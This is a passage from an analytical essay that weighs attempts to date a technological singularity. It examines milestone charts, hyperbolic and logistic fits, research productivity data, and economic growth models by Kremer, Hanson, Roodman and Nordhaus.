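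Kelly's argument combines two points. The first is that the horizontal axis of Kurzweil's charts measures time before the present, so intervals proportional to that time must shrink to nothing on the day someone draws the chart. This is correct, and it is a serious objection to reading any date from the charts. The second, which Winston's graphs illustrate, applies to exponential curves because they look the same from everywhere along their length. It doesn't apply to a hyperbola, whose date t* stays fixed as time passes. A forecaster fitting a true hyperbola in 1800 would get roughly the same t* as one fitting it in 2000.

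Cutting Modis's list off at 1800 can't test Kelly's claim about that year, because a modern list maker has already reduced the eighteenth century to one or two events. A contemporary of Franklin's might have included lightning conductors, balloons, the discovery of oxygen and two revolutions.

Kurzweil answered Drum by email and Kelly in an essay, *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (Kurzweil, 2006), which called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He pointed out that a logarithmic axis for time before the present cannot go into the future, and he said the charts were meant only to show that change had accelerated in the past. In his view, forecasters may extend a straight line only when the time axis is linear and the other axis is logarithmic, and even then they must show that the technology behind the trend won't run into a limit. He gave as an example his chart of how long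 people took to adopt inventions such as the telephone, television and mobile phones.

He also denied that his idea involved infinity. Exponential growth can become transformative without any break in the curve. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000 and then 40,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, it was growing from 10 million to 20 million and then 40 million, and was changing the world even though the curve looked identical on a logarithmic scale.

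This is a good answer to Drum, and it gives up any claim to date the singularity from the milestones. Kurzweil's own rule forbids extending them into the future, because they don't form a straight line on the kind of graph he allows for forecasting. It is a weaker answer to the selection objection. If list makers favor recent events, their charts will show acceleration in the past too, which is all Kurzweil still wanted them to show.

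Korotayev avoids the problem with the axis by measuring time before t* rather than before the present, and fitting t* to the data. The fitted date could in principle be far from the date when the list was made, but the two lists he used gave dates only about 30 years after they were made.

### Modis on Kurzweil's data

Some of the sharpest criticism of Kurzweil's charts came from Modis, who had supplied much of their data. In *The Singularity Myth*, a review of Kurzweil's book, Modis (2006) accused Kurzweil of neglecting ordinary scientific checks. Modis wrote that all the data for the charts in the first chapter came from two of his own articles. His objections apply mainly to the chart that combines fifteen lists.

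Modis tried to find independent sources and admitted that he had not fully succeeded. Boyer gave him a list without dates, so Modis added the dates himself. Another list consisted of Modis's own guesses, and he thought the other twelve lists had heavily influenced both. One source was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online and that later disappeared. Only Sagan's list came with dates and covered the whole span from the big bang to the present. The rest covered shorter periods, and their authors gave most attention to their own subjects.

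Kurzweil then added a fifteenth list, Modis's average of thirteen of the others, and presented the chart as evidence from fifteen independent sources. An average of existing lists contains no new evidence, so it should not count as a separate source. Counting it doesn't change the shape of the chart, but overstates how many people found the pattern.

The appendix to Modis's 2002 article shows how rough the dates are. One list puts the big bang 13 billion years ago and another puts it 20 billion years ago. Modern humans appear 100,000 years ago on the list from *Britannica* and 15,000 years ago on the list from the American Museum of Natural History, for which Modis supplied the exact figures. The 15,000-year figure is presumably a mistake.

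Boyer also ended his list with two future milestones, in which humans would devastate other species and the environment and then disappear. Modis left both out of his data because they had not happened, but mentioned them in his review to show that one of Kurzweil's own sources expected a very different future.

Modis's statistical complaint is less convincing. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) repeated his earlier point that a high correlation does not make one curve a good representation of another, since an almost vertical straight line and an almost level one are perfectly correlated. That is true of two given lines, but it is not a fair criticism of a curve fitted by least squares, where R² measures the gaps that remain after the fit. Modis preferred a chi-square test, which compares each gap with the uncertainty of the data point. His better argument is that Kurzweil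 never estimated those uncertainties.

### Independent lists and the population record

Korotayev has two replies to the charge of selection bias. The first is that Panov made his list from different sources and without knowing of Modis's, yet the two lists gave almost the same equation. This is a strong reply to the suspicion of a bias personal to Modis, but Schmidhuber and the 2006 blog post describe a bias that everybody alive at the same time would share. Modis and Panov both made their lists around 2000. If each spread his events roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, both would get an exponent close to 1 and a date not far from 2000, even if they worked independently.

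Modis accepted that his account of the universe was a human one. "In a way, the human point of view is all that counts!" he wrote. That may be reasonable for describing how the past looks to people now, but a forecast needs a pattern that would look the same to people in another century.

The second reply is stronger. Korotayev points to von Foerster's population curve, which has a similar formula and a singularity date of 2027. Population did grow hyperbolically for centuries. Historians have to estimate ancient populations, but those estimates don't depend on choosing which events are interesting enough to include.

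Population growth could even explain the later part of the milestone curve. If people make important discoveries at a fixed rate per head, a larger population will make them more often. The 2006 blogger had suggested in an earlier post that two breakthroughs per century per billion people would account for the acceleration over the last two thousand years. Dividing Korotayev's formula for the milestones by the rounded population formula gives about one milestone per century per billion people. On this view, list makers did not invent the acceleration.

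However, under this explanation the charts no longer give a singularity date, because population growth stopped following the hyperbola decades ago. At one milestone per century per billion people, today's population would produce one about every 13 years, and the interval would shrink only as fast as the population grew. Population also can't explain the part of the chart before humans existed, which is most of it. The blog post suggests that population drove the historical part and that the choice of events also had some effect, but it describes the data as too sparse and arbitrary to separate the two.

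The agreement between the dates is also weak evidence. The milestone lists were bound to converge near the time they were made, and the population curve happened to reach infinity in the early twenty-first century, so anyone who made such a list around 2000 would have found that the two dates roughly matched.

Patents can also be counted without a historian choosing which events matter. Bellina's group examined American patents from 1800 to 2020 and found that their number rose rapidly until about 1860 and then grew exponentially, with no date at which it would become infinite. The number of distinct technology codes, which the patent office uses to classify inventions, grew linearly until 1980. Patents are a poor measure of importance, and changes in the law affect how many people apply. Still, the patent record shows no hyperbolic growth in the period that determines the date on the milestone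 charts.

### Tests that could decide

The most direct test would use lists that people made in earlier centuries. If history follows Korotayev's curve, an old list should converge on about 2029, as a modern one does. If list makers favour their own times, it should converge on a date close to when it was made.

The difference should be large enough to see. On Korotayev's curve, the two centuries before 1800 contain only about one milestone, and the next would be expected after more than a hundred years. Someone in 1800 who followed the evenly spaced pattern would have listed events from about 5, 11, 26, 59 and 135 years earlier. A chronicler of that time would probably have started with the Creation, a few thousand years earlier, but the test needs only the last few centuries. Adams's 1909 essay is suggestive because his main calculation put the end of the series just twelve years later,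 but it is not a clean case because he derived his later phases from a rule instead of choosing events.

Modis calculated that an exponential trend implied milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and reported that none had appeared. This is not a fully reliable test, because people may be unable to recognise a milestone so soon. *Predicting History* describes an attempt to train computer models to pick out historically important documents from large archives. The models found some of them, but they rated too many documents as important and missed many that historians later valued. If historical importance is this hard to judge at the time, the last few entries on any list, which determine t*, are the most likely to change.

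A third approach is to state a rule for choosing events before making the list. Without one, there are so many candidate events that quite different series can look natural. In their introduction to a 2024 special issue of the Journal of Big History, Korotayev and two colleagues describe one series in which the intervals shrink by a factor of about 4.67 and another in which the factor is about 15. Both numbers come from mathematical theories. Between 4 billion years ago and 20 years ago, the first factor allows about a dozen steps and the second only seven. Korotayev and his colleagues concluded that the field needs more precisely defined criteria.

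Aunger (2007), in *A rigorous periodization of 'big' history*, proposed such a criterion from physics. A system such as a cell or an industrial economy sustains itself with a steady flow of energy. Aunger counts a transition only when a system moves from one steady state to another that handles a greater flow. This is less subjective than asking which events were important, although someone still has to decide which systems to examine and when each change began.

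## The case that the same data point to a slowdown

A hyperbolic trend has to break before it reaches t*, and it may do so by slowing down. The fitted date may mark an inflection point, when change is at its fastest. In 2002, Modis drew this conclusion from his milestones.

### Modis's bell curve

Modis assigns each milestone a "complexity jump", which in his units equals one divided by the number of years until the next milestone. The Industrial Revolution, 125 years before the next milestone, has a jump of 0.008, and the cluster around DNA and the transistor, with 45 years, has a jump of 0.022. He plots the jumps against each milestone's number in the list, because on a calendar scale the curve would stay flat for billions of years and then become almost vertical.

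Modis fitted two curves to these points. In one, each jump is about 2.1 times as large as the last. He calls this curve exponential, but in calendar time it is hyperbolic, with infinitely many milestones before 2026. In the other, total complexity follows a logistic curve, so the jumps, which measure its slope, follow a bell:

jump = Mα / [(1 + e^(−α(x − x₀))) (1 + e^(α(x − x₀)))]

Here x is the milestone's number, M is the ceiling for total complexity, α sets the steepness, and x₀ is the point at which the jumps are largest. In the best fit, x₀ was 27.89, just before milestone 28, the internet. Modis dated this point to about 1990 and concluded that the rate of change had already peaked.

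A chi-square test gave the logistic curve a confidence level of 70 per cent and the exponential 30 per cent. The second figure means that if the exponential were true, about three data sets in ten would fit it at least as badly as this one did, which is far too many to justify rejecting it. Neither figure is the probability that the curve is right. The two curves differ noticeably only at the last point, so the case for a peak in 1990 depends heavily on one interval. After the 1950 milestone, the exponential implies a gap of about 29 years and the logistic about 42, and the actual gap on Modis's list is 45. Modis also inferred from the curve's symmetry that the universe is about halfway through its life, but the fit is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

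Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, added an argument from physics. Coffee and cream are easy to describe when they are separate or fully mixed, and hardest to describe halfway through, while they are swirling together. Entropy, roughly the amount of disorder, rises throughout, and Modis proposes that complexity is the rate at which it rises. Entropy in a closed cup must level off, so complexity must peak and then fall.

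But the Earth constantly receives energy from the sun, and Modis accepts that his milestones describe an open system. Even if complexity has to decline eventually, the coffee cup example is no reason to expect the decline in this century rather than in a billion years.

### The predicted milestones

The table shows the predicted dates of the next milestones under each curve. In 2002 Modis counted forward from 2000. The dates he gave in later work are about five years earlier, apparently because he counted from the 1995 internet milestone.

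| Milestone after the internet | Exponential, 2002 | Exponential, later version | Logistic, 2002 | Logistic, later version |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 2013 | 2009 | 2038 | 2033 |
| Second | 2020 | 2015 | 2083 | 2078 |
| Third | 2023 | 2018 | 2152 | 2146 |

Modis now counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as the next milestone after the internet. It came 28 years later, whereas the exponential curve had implied a gap of about 13 years and the logistic curve 38. The logistic was closer, though still off by 10 years. The exponential also implied that an unlimited number of milestones would have occurred by now, but Modis has identified only one since the internet.

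That count depends on his judgement. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) groups AI, big data and social media into a single milestone dated 2023, although social media had hundreds of millions of users by 2010. If social media were listed separately, the exponential's first prediction would have been nearly on time. In 2012 Modis wrote that he had been told he should have included Facebook. He asked whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and then whether the acceleration might be an illusion caused by people forgetting older events. He has since answered that the fit depends mostly on milestones since the Renaissance, and that people are unlikely to have forgotten the greatest events of that period.

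Adding AI and updating the other data also moved the peak. In the new fits, x₀ is about 13.7 on a shorter list, where the internet is number 13 and AI is number 14. The same conversion that gave 1990 now gives a peak around 2015. The estimated ceiling rose by 34 or 41 per cent, depending on which events Modis included.

No interval on the new list is longer than the one before it. The last three are 46, 46 and 28 years, so the acceleration paused but the pace never slowed. The slowdown appears only in Modis's forecast, which puts the next milestone around 2050, perhaps a cluster of advances in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing, and the following one between 2085 and 2092. A milestone of comparable importance in the 2030s would count strongly against that forecast.

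### Korotayev and LePoire

Korotayev reaches a similar conclusion from population data. World population once followed a hyperbolic curve with roughly the same singularity date as the milestones, but it left that curve decades before the date. He puts the turning point at 1973, for world output as well as population, and argues that the pace of major innovation has also begun to slow. On this view, 2027 or 2029 is the latest the old trend could have ended.

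His evidence for a slowdown comes from population and from other writers' work on economic growth and science. His fit to the milestones does not itself show one. The analogy with population is also imperfect, because population growth slowed when people chose to have smaller families, which may eventually reduce the number of inventors but doesn't make inventions harder to find.

In *Potential Economic and Energy Indicators of Inflection in Complexity*, LePoire looks for physical and social causes. He divides the past into three phases: the evolution of life, which began about five billion years ago; of humans, about five million years ago; and of civilisation, about five thousand years ago. If the pattern continued, the next phase would last five years and the one after it two days. He considers this too short for people to develop and test new technologies, let alone find the energy to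 run them.

LePoire estimates that people in the late Renaissance used about 500 watts each, five times the energy in their food, and that Americans now use about 15,000. He expects more expensive energy, scarcer resources and the cost of protecting the environment to slow further change. However, he calculates that Americans would use about twice as much energy without the efficiency gains made since the 1970s. In *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, he points out that the human brain, one of the most complex objects known, runs on about 20 watts, which suggests that complexity can increase without a proportional increase in energy use.

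His other indicator is progress in physics. He sorted a list of historic discoveries into twelve fields and found that they followed a logistic curve, with the fastest progress around 1925. Since much technology grew out of physics, he expects a slowdown in physics to spread to technology. Lists of great discoveries have the same selection problem as lists of milestones, and technology can also draw on biology or computer science. LePoire doesn't expect progress to stop, and half the discoveries on a logistic curve come after its inflection point.

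### Why early curves look alike

All the curves in this table describe a hypothetical quantity that stands at 100 today and is growing by 2 per cent a year.

| Curve | Level 30 years ago | What happens next |
|---|---:|---|
| Logistic, ceiling 300 | 51 | Inflection point in 23 years |
| Logistic, ceiling 400 | 52 | Inflection point in 41 years |
| Logistic, ceiling 500 | 53 | Inflection point in 55 years |
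| Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | 54 | Inflection point in 99 years |
| Exponential | 55 | Growth continues at 2 per cent |
| Hyperbolic, φ = 1.25 | 57 | Infinite in 200 years |

A historian whose figures could be wrong by 10 per cent could not choose between these curves. Raising the ceiling from 300 to 400 changes the level thirty years ago by about one unit but delays the inflection point by 18 years. If K is the ceiling, X the present level and α the logistic curve's initial growth rate, the inflection point is ln(K/X − 1)/α years away. The forecaster can measure X but has to infer K from growth that has barely begun to slow.

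Modis calculated that when a logistic curve has reached 13 per cent of its ceiling, the matching exponential is only 15 per cent above it. He regarded this as the point at which the two become clearly distinguishable, and the quantity can still grow more than sevenfold after that. His population fits show how much an estimated ceiling can change with the data used. Data from the time of Christ to 2000 gave a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, with an error of up to 75 per cent, whereas data since 1950 gave about 9 billion.

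Logistic forecasts sometimes work. Modis fitted a logistic curve to American AIDS deaths up to 1988 and correctly predicted that they would level off at a little over 2 per cent of all deaths in the 1990s. He was less successful with the internet. In 2012 he repeated an estimate that American use had reached its ceiling at 72 per cent of the population, and that use outside America and the European Union would level off at 33 per cent. He allowed for a later wave of growth, but more than nine in ten Americans and more than two-thirds of people worldwide are now online.

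Forecasters have already tried the same thing with AI. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted S-shaped curves to measurements by METR, a research group that tests how long a task AI systems can complete. These curves fitted better than the alternatives tried and implied a plateau in the near future. According to *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the next model released was well above the forecast. The essay lists other predictions of a levelling-off that came too early, including repeated official forecasts that the growth of solar power was about to stall.

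The essay suggests assuming that a trend nobody understands will last about as long again as it already has. If AI's rapid progress began in 2019, this rule gives a 22 per cent chance that it ends within two years. The rule is a reasonable defence against seeing inflection points everywhere, but its result depends on the start date chosen, and knowledge of the trend's causes should override it.

### Whether research has become less productive

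Data on research effort provide a more direct test than extending a curve. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured research productivity by dividing the growth rate of various technologies by the number of researchers working on them. They estimated that number by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. The density of computer chips kept doubling about every two years, but each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research productivity fell by a factor of 41 from the 1930s, halving about every 13 years.

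These figures show that companies had to increase their research effort rapidly to keep chip technology improving at a constant pace. The result depends on measuring output as a percentage growth rate. Each doubling adds more transistors than the last, so productivity measured as transistors added per researcher would have risen enormously. The percentage measure is still the right one for asking whether a fixed research effort can sustain exponential growth, and the evidence is strong that it can't. Progress slows if effort stops growing fast enough, so it matters whether AI can supply more of that effort.

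Evidence from citations is weaker. In *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk scored 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents on a scale from −1 to 1. A paper scores high if later papers cite it without citing the works it built on, a sign that it has displaced them. Between 1945 and 2010, average scores for papers fell by more than 90 per cent in every broad field.

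Holst and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, attributed the decline to faulty records. A paper with no recorded references automatically gets the top score, and such records were more common among older papers, although most of the original documents did contain references. Park and his colleagues replied that a significant decline remains without those records. But they had also found that the number of highly disruptive works stayed fairly stable while the literature grew much larger, so the falling share of disruptive work does not mean that science produced fewer breakthroughs.

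### Faster mathematics and slower testing

These studies describe research before AI could do much of it. AI has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and Anthropic reports that its models write most of its new code. The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of progress because it doesn't measure the software's quality or how much sooner it was finished. Solving the Navier–Stokes problem is better evidence, because mathematicians had failed to do so for decades.

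This is some evidence against a general slowdown in invention, though it doesn't show that technology as a whole is changing faster. A computer can check a formal proof in minutes and run a program's tests almost as quickly, but a new drug needs trials in patients and a new material needs a factory.

AI that speeds up the earlier stages of research may therefore move the bottleneck to testing. Suppose it saves a scientist seven hours in a forty-hour week. If she spends them thinking up more hypotheses but can't test them any faster, her backlog grows and she settles no more questions than before.

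Even if she put all seven hours back into equally productive work, she would get only about a fifth more done. If testing took half of a project's time and AI made everything else ten times as fast, the project would still finish less than twice as quickly.

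## Dates from the history of population and world output

For most of history, more invention required more people. Economists have used this idea to explain why population and output accelerated for so long. Some economists and physicists have also used the record of that acceleration to estimate when the next great change will come.

### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, derives hyperbolic growth from two assumptions. The first is that inventing an idea takes the same resources however many people use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, a population twice as large improves technology twice as fast. The second, from Thomas Malthus, is that whenever income rises above a subsistence level, population grows until income falls back to it, so better technology raises population instead of income per person.

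Let A be the level of technology and p the population, and let land be fixed. Output is Ap^α, where α is below 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the last. Income per person is A/p^(1−α). If income stays at subsistence, population must grow 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. Kremer puts 1 − α, the share of output that goes to landowners, at about a third, so a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 3 per cent more people.

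Technology grows at the rate gp, where g is research productivity per person. Putting the two together gives

p′/p = gp/(1 − α), or p′ = [g/(1 − α)]p²

This is the equation X′ = gX^φ with φ = 2, the case that von Foerster's group had fitted to population in 1960 without an economic theory.

Kremer tested the equation on population estimates for 37 periods, starting in one million BCE. He found that the yearly growth rate, in per cent, was about 0.52 times the population in billions, with an intercept close to zero. If technology improved at a pace unrelated to population, the growth rate would be the same at every population size. Population explained 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates, or 62 per cent when he gave longer periods more weight. This weighting is appropriate because growth averaged over many centuries is less noisy than growth over a decade, and it hardly changed the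 slope. When he estimated φ from the data, the results ranged from about 1.9 to 2.4.

Starting from the three billion people alive in 1960, his weighted slope of 0.504 implies that population would become infinite in 2026, though he did not use the slope to forecast a date.

Three other sets of population estimates also gave a positive slope. They add less independent evidence than they seem to, because historians of population have long copied and adjusted one another's figures.

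Kremer's second, more original test compares the Old World with the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island, which rising seas cut off from it and from one another when the ice age ended. If ideas come from people, the regions with more land, and so more people at the start, should have advanced faster. The table compares estimated population densities around 1500 with those the model predicts when its constant is set to match the Old World.

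| Region | Land area, million km² | People per km², estimated | People per km², predicted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The level of technology followed the order of land area. The Americas had cities and calendars. Mainland Australians had boomerangs and spear-throwers, while Tasmanians had neither and had even lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that five regions would fall into this order by chance once in 120 times.

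That calculation assumes that every order would be equally likely if population didn't matter, but large regions also have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. The model puts the density of the Americas at less than a sixth of its estimated value, and it needs a constant about six times the one from the population record. The island test supports a link between population and invention, but not this precise equation.

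### Johansen and Sornette's date of 2052

Kremer used his curve to explain the past. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette (2001) used a similar curve to estimate that an era would end in 2052, give or take ten years.

They began by fitting a simple power law, A + B(t* − t)^z, where t* is the date of the singularity, to world population and world output over the last two thousand years and to stock market indices. The fit to population gave a date of 2078, the Dow Jones index 2068 and the S&P index 2067. The fit to output did not give a date. When they set t* at 2040, 2050 and 2060 in turn, the curve followed the output data satisfactorily each time.

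Since quite different dates fitted almost equally well, they added a term for oscillations:

p = A + B(t* − t)^β + C(t* − t)^β cos(ω ln(t* − t) + ψ)

The last term makes population rise above and fall below the trend in waves, each about 2.8 times shorter than the one before. The waves converge on t*, so their timing helps locate it. This formula moved the best fit for population from 2078 to 2056. A more elaborate version put the Dow Jones singularity in 2053.

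The oscillating formula fitted the population series about four times more closely than the simple curve. But it has seven adjustable constants, three more than the simple curve, and three extra constants would improve almost any fit to a series with so few points. A second solution for population fitted nearly as well as the first and gave a date of 2079.

The ten-year margin comes from refitting eight versions of the population data, with a few points added or removed at either end. Seven versions gave similar dates. The eighth, which stopped in 1970, gave a different date, and the paper left it out of the range. The margin therefore shows how much the date moves when a few points change, assuming the formula is right. It doesn't cover the paper's alternative date of 2079.

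The fit to the Dow Jones also predicted that the index would reach 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020, and 100,000 in 2026. The index first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024. Early in 2026 it stood at about 50,000, half the predicted level. The prediction was this far off only a quarter of a century after the fit, even though the Dow Jones series had by far the most data.

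Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had peaked around 1970, and they regarded the slowdown as the start of the change of regime they predicted. This interpretation protects the theory from the most obvious evidence against it, but it also means that 2052 no longer marks a particular event.

### Hanson's growth modes

The output series came from the economic historian Brad DeLong by way of Robin Hanson, who was working on a competing explanation of the same data. DeLong (1998) had inferred world output from population estimates, using a relation between income and population growth from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Any curve fitted to the early part of the series is therefore mostly fitted to population.

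*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes the history of world output as a series of distinct growth modes rather than a smooth acceleration. In each mode, the economy grows at a constant rate for a very long time, until a new way of growing takes over. Hanson found three such modes and added the growth of animal brains as a precursor.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Times faster than the last |
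|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 150 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 250 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 140 |

Hanson joined two modes x and y with the formula (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). With a = 1 this is a plain sum, a larger a makes the change more sudden, and an a close to zero makes it very gradual. The fitted value of a was 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with hunting for land, and only 0.094 for industry, which helped farmers as much as it replaced them. The change to industry is so gradual in this model that the new mode does not overtake the old one until 2020.

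Hanson's curve had an average error of 1.7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. It has eight adjustable constants and a simple hyperbola has two or three, so some of its advantage was guaranteed.

To estimate the speed of the next mode, he assumed that the jump would resemble earlier ones. Output doubled about 246 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by 246 gives just over 9 days. The jump from farming to industry was a factor of 144, which gives 16 days, and the jump from brain growth to hunting gives 15 days. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow about 67-million-fold in a year.

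This estimate dates the next growth mode by counting doublings. Hunting dominated for about two million years, or 8.9 of its doubling times, and farming for 6,876 years, or 7.6 of its doubling times. If industry, with a doubling time of 6.3 years, dominates for another 7.6 or 8.9 doublings after 2020, the next mode would arrive in 2067 or 2075. If it instead lasts for sixteen doublings, as the growth of brain size did, the date would be 2120.

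Hanson also tried estimating the date from how much world output grew during each mode. By that rule, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996, because industry had already multiplied output by more than hunting or farming did. The two rules are equally natural, but their dates differ by almost a century.

Three modes provide only two jumps in speed. Suppose that every jump is a random draw from the same unknown range, which is the assumption most favourable to the forecast. The next jump is then equally likely to be the smallest, the middle or the largest of the three, so the chance that it falls between the first two is one in three. Counting brain growth as a mode raises the chance to one in two. The forecast range of 9 to 16 days is narrow because the earlier jumps happened to be similar, and it isn't a margin of error. These odds also depend on there being a next mode.

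The number of modes is a modeling choice. Hanson fitted the data nearly as well with a plain sum of four modes, adding one with a doubling time of 58 years between farming and an industrial mode that doubles every 15 years. In that model, the earlier jumps imply a next doubling time of between about 18 days and four years.

He tested the method using only data up to 1900. The three-mode model got the industrial doubling time almost exactly right, at 6.4 years, but put the takeover by industry in 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that the timing estimates were less reliable than the growth rates.

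Growth since then has also been slower than the formula predicts. The formula sets growth at the moment of takeover to the average of the two modes' rates, which gives about 5.7 per cent a year around 2020 and still rising. Actual growth has been nearer 3 per cent. The allowance for better and more varied goods in DeLong's preferred series adds only about 0.7 points a year. In the final version of the paper, Hanson (2000) said that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, which is about as strong a claim as the pattern can support.

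### Roodman's model with random shocks

A smooth curve treats every departure from it as an error in the data. But a plague or a drought changes what happens afterwards, since a smaller economy has fewer resources with which to grow. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, built this into a model of gross world product. In outline it is

growth rate = sY^B + δ + random shock

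Y is world output, s sets the pace, and δ allows for decay, for example through lost knowledge. The exponent B measures how strongly the size of the economy raises its growth rate, and B + 1 corresponds to φ. If B is zero, growth is exponential apart from the shocks.

Roodman assembled estimates of world output back to 10,000 BCE, when, he assumed, about four million people lived on the equivalent of $400 a year each. The model's constants determine how probable each output figure is, given the one before it, and he chose the constants that made the whole sequence most probable. He gave the oldest figures a third of the weight of modern ones, and used one figure per decade after 1950 so that short business cycles would not distort the long trend.

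The estimate of B was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In half of the model's possible futures, output starts from its 2019 level and reaches infinity by 2047. The chance that it never does is about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

The standard error of the median date is 8 years. This measures uncertainty about the median only, and individual futures can fall well outside that range. The median also changed with the data used. With a series going back a million years, the median was 2060 using figures for every year since 1950 and 2041 using one figure per decade.

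The million-year version also gave early humans a 97.8 per cent chance of never reaching an explosion. Roodman suggests that humanity may have been lucky, and that only a lucky species would be around to fit the model. His other explanation, that the model leaves out too much, is more natural. The model has a single variable, so it can't represent how population and income bring each other back into balance, and it uses the same constants before and after the evolution of language.

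A commenter on *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman's plain-language account of the work, objected that the explosion follows from the equation Roodman chose. This is only partly right, because the equation also allows exponential growth, which the data decisively ruled out. But Roodman did assume that one value of B applies to all of history, including the last fifty years.

The model's main difficulty is that its forecast depends on the size of the economy and not on its recent growth rate. With an exponent of φ = 1.55, output would have to be growing at about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019 to become infinite in 2047, as the model forecasts. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is an average of 3.7 per cent a year. A forecast that started from that rate in 2019 and used the same exponent would give a date of about 2069.

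For the same reason, the date moves later whenever output grows more slowly than the equation predicts. Output has grown by roughly 3 per cent a year since 2019, and using today's level in the same equation moves the projected explosion from 2047 to about 2051.

Roodman answers that steady growth is harder to explain. In his more detailed model, the growth of every input (technology, capital, population and skills) depends on output, which makes constant growth almost impossible. Economists usually produce constant growth by assuming that some input grows at a fixed rate set outside the model. Population is the obvious candidate, but its growth in the United States fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about the same pace. He therefore thinks that the last two centuries of steady growth in the richest countries could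 be a temporary departure from the long acceleration. They could equally be the start of a slower pattern of growth.

In an earlier draft, Roodman suggested that a model with several interacting variables might better reproduce the recent stability. He also noted that explosive growth can turn into a collapse if natural resources can be used up. He concludes broadly that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth make it look, and the evidence supports this conclusion much better than it supports the 2047 date.

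### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of a coming singularity instead of extending a curve. He asked what the economy would look like if computers were about to cause explosive growth, and checked whether the actual economy looked like that.

In his model everything depends on how easily information and computing can replace other things. If firms can substitute computers for workers without running into diminishing returns, they will keep buying computers as the price falls, and growth will accelerate. If computers and workers need each other, the scarce workers will hold growth back however cheap computing becomes. The same applies to shoppers, who may or may not spend a growing share of their income on the goods that computers make cheaper. He looked for the following signs, mainly in American data:

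- **Faster productivity growth.** If machines were taking over production, output per unit of input should rise at an increasing rate. It had slowed since the early 1970s, apart from a revival around the turn of the century.
- **A rising share of income for capital.** The owners of machines should receive more and workers less. This was happening, but slowly.
- **More capital per unit of output.** Firms should be piling up machines faster than output grows. Nordhaus found no such acceleration.
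- **A growing share of information technology in the capital stock.** This was happening too.
- **Faster wage growth.** In the model, workers become much more productive as the explosion approaches, so their pay should accelerate. It had not.
- **Spending that shifts towards goods with falling prices.** Spending had tended to move the other way, towards services such as health care whose costs keep rising.

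The two positive signs gave little support for an early date. Nordhaus estimated that, at the pace of the time, they would take on the order of a century to reach the levels associated with a singularity. For example, if capital's share of income were 40 per cent and rose by half a percentage point a year, it would take 120 years to reach 100 per cent. Kendiukhov also reads the tests as evidence that the singularity is not near.

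This is good evidence about the computers of the last half-century, which mostly complemented skilled workers, but weaker evidence about a machine that could do a worker's whole job. Such a machine would not affect wages or capital shares until it existed and was cheap enough to use. The tests would then give years of warning only if firms adopted it gradually.

### How the feedback broke

Kremer's full model explains how hyperbolic population growth ended as well as how it began. Population can grow only so fast, but the pace of invention kept rising with the number of people. Eventually technology improved faster than population could grow, and income per person began to rise above subsistence.

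Higher incomes then helped cause the demographic transition, partly because parents gave up more income for each hour they spent on children. So the income growth that the feedback produced also broke the link from output to population.

Roodman's algebra shows that steady growth becomes possible again if at least one important input stops responding to output, because the other inputs then run into diminishing returns. A firm that doubles its machines but not its workers, for example, gets less than twice the output.

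### Workers that can be copied

As Alexander suggested, AI could restore that link by turning money directly into researchers. The same argument applies to other kinds of labour, because an AI system that can do a person's job is software, and anyone with enough computers can run as many copies as they like.

Suppose an AI worker costs as much to build as it earns in a year, and its owners spend half its earnings on more AI workers. The workforce then grows by 50 per cent a year. If research by those workers doubles what each earns relative to its cost, the workforce grows by 100 per cent a year. The growth rate rises with the size of the economy, as in Kremer's model, but a new worker takes months to build instead of twenty years to raise.

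In Hanson's economic model, which Sandberg describes, AI is at first too expensive, and firms buy ordinary computers that make human workers more useful. As the price of AI falls, machines begin to replace people, and wages fall with the price of computers. Growth becomes at least ten times as fast as today, with doubling times measured in months. The change would be quicker still if faster growth sped up technology, an effect the model leaves out.

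The argument is sound if machines can do every kind of work that production needs. Most of the objections concern that condition.

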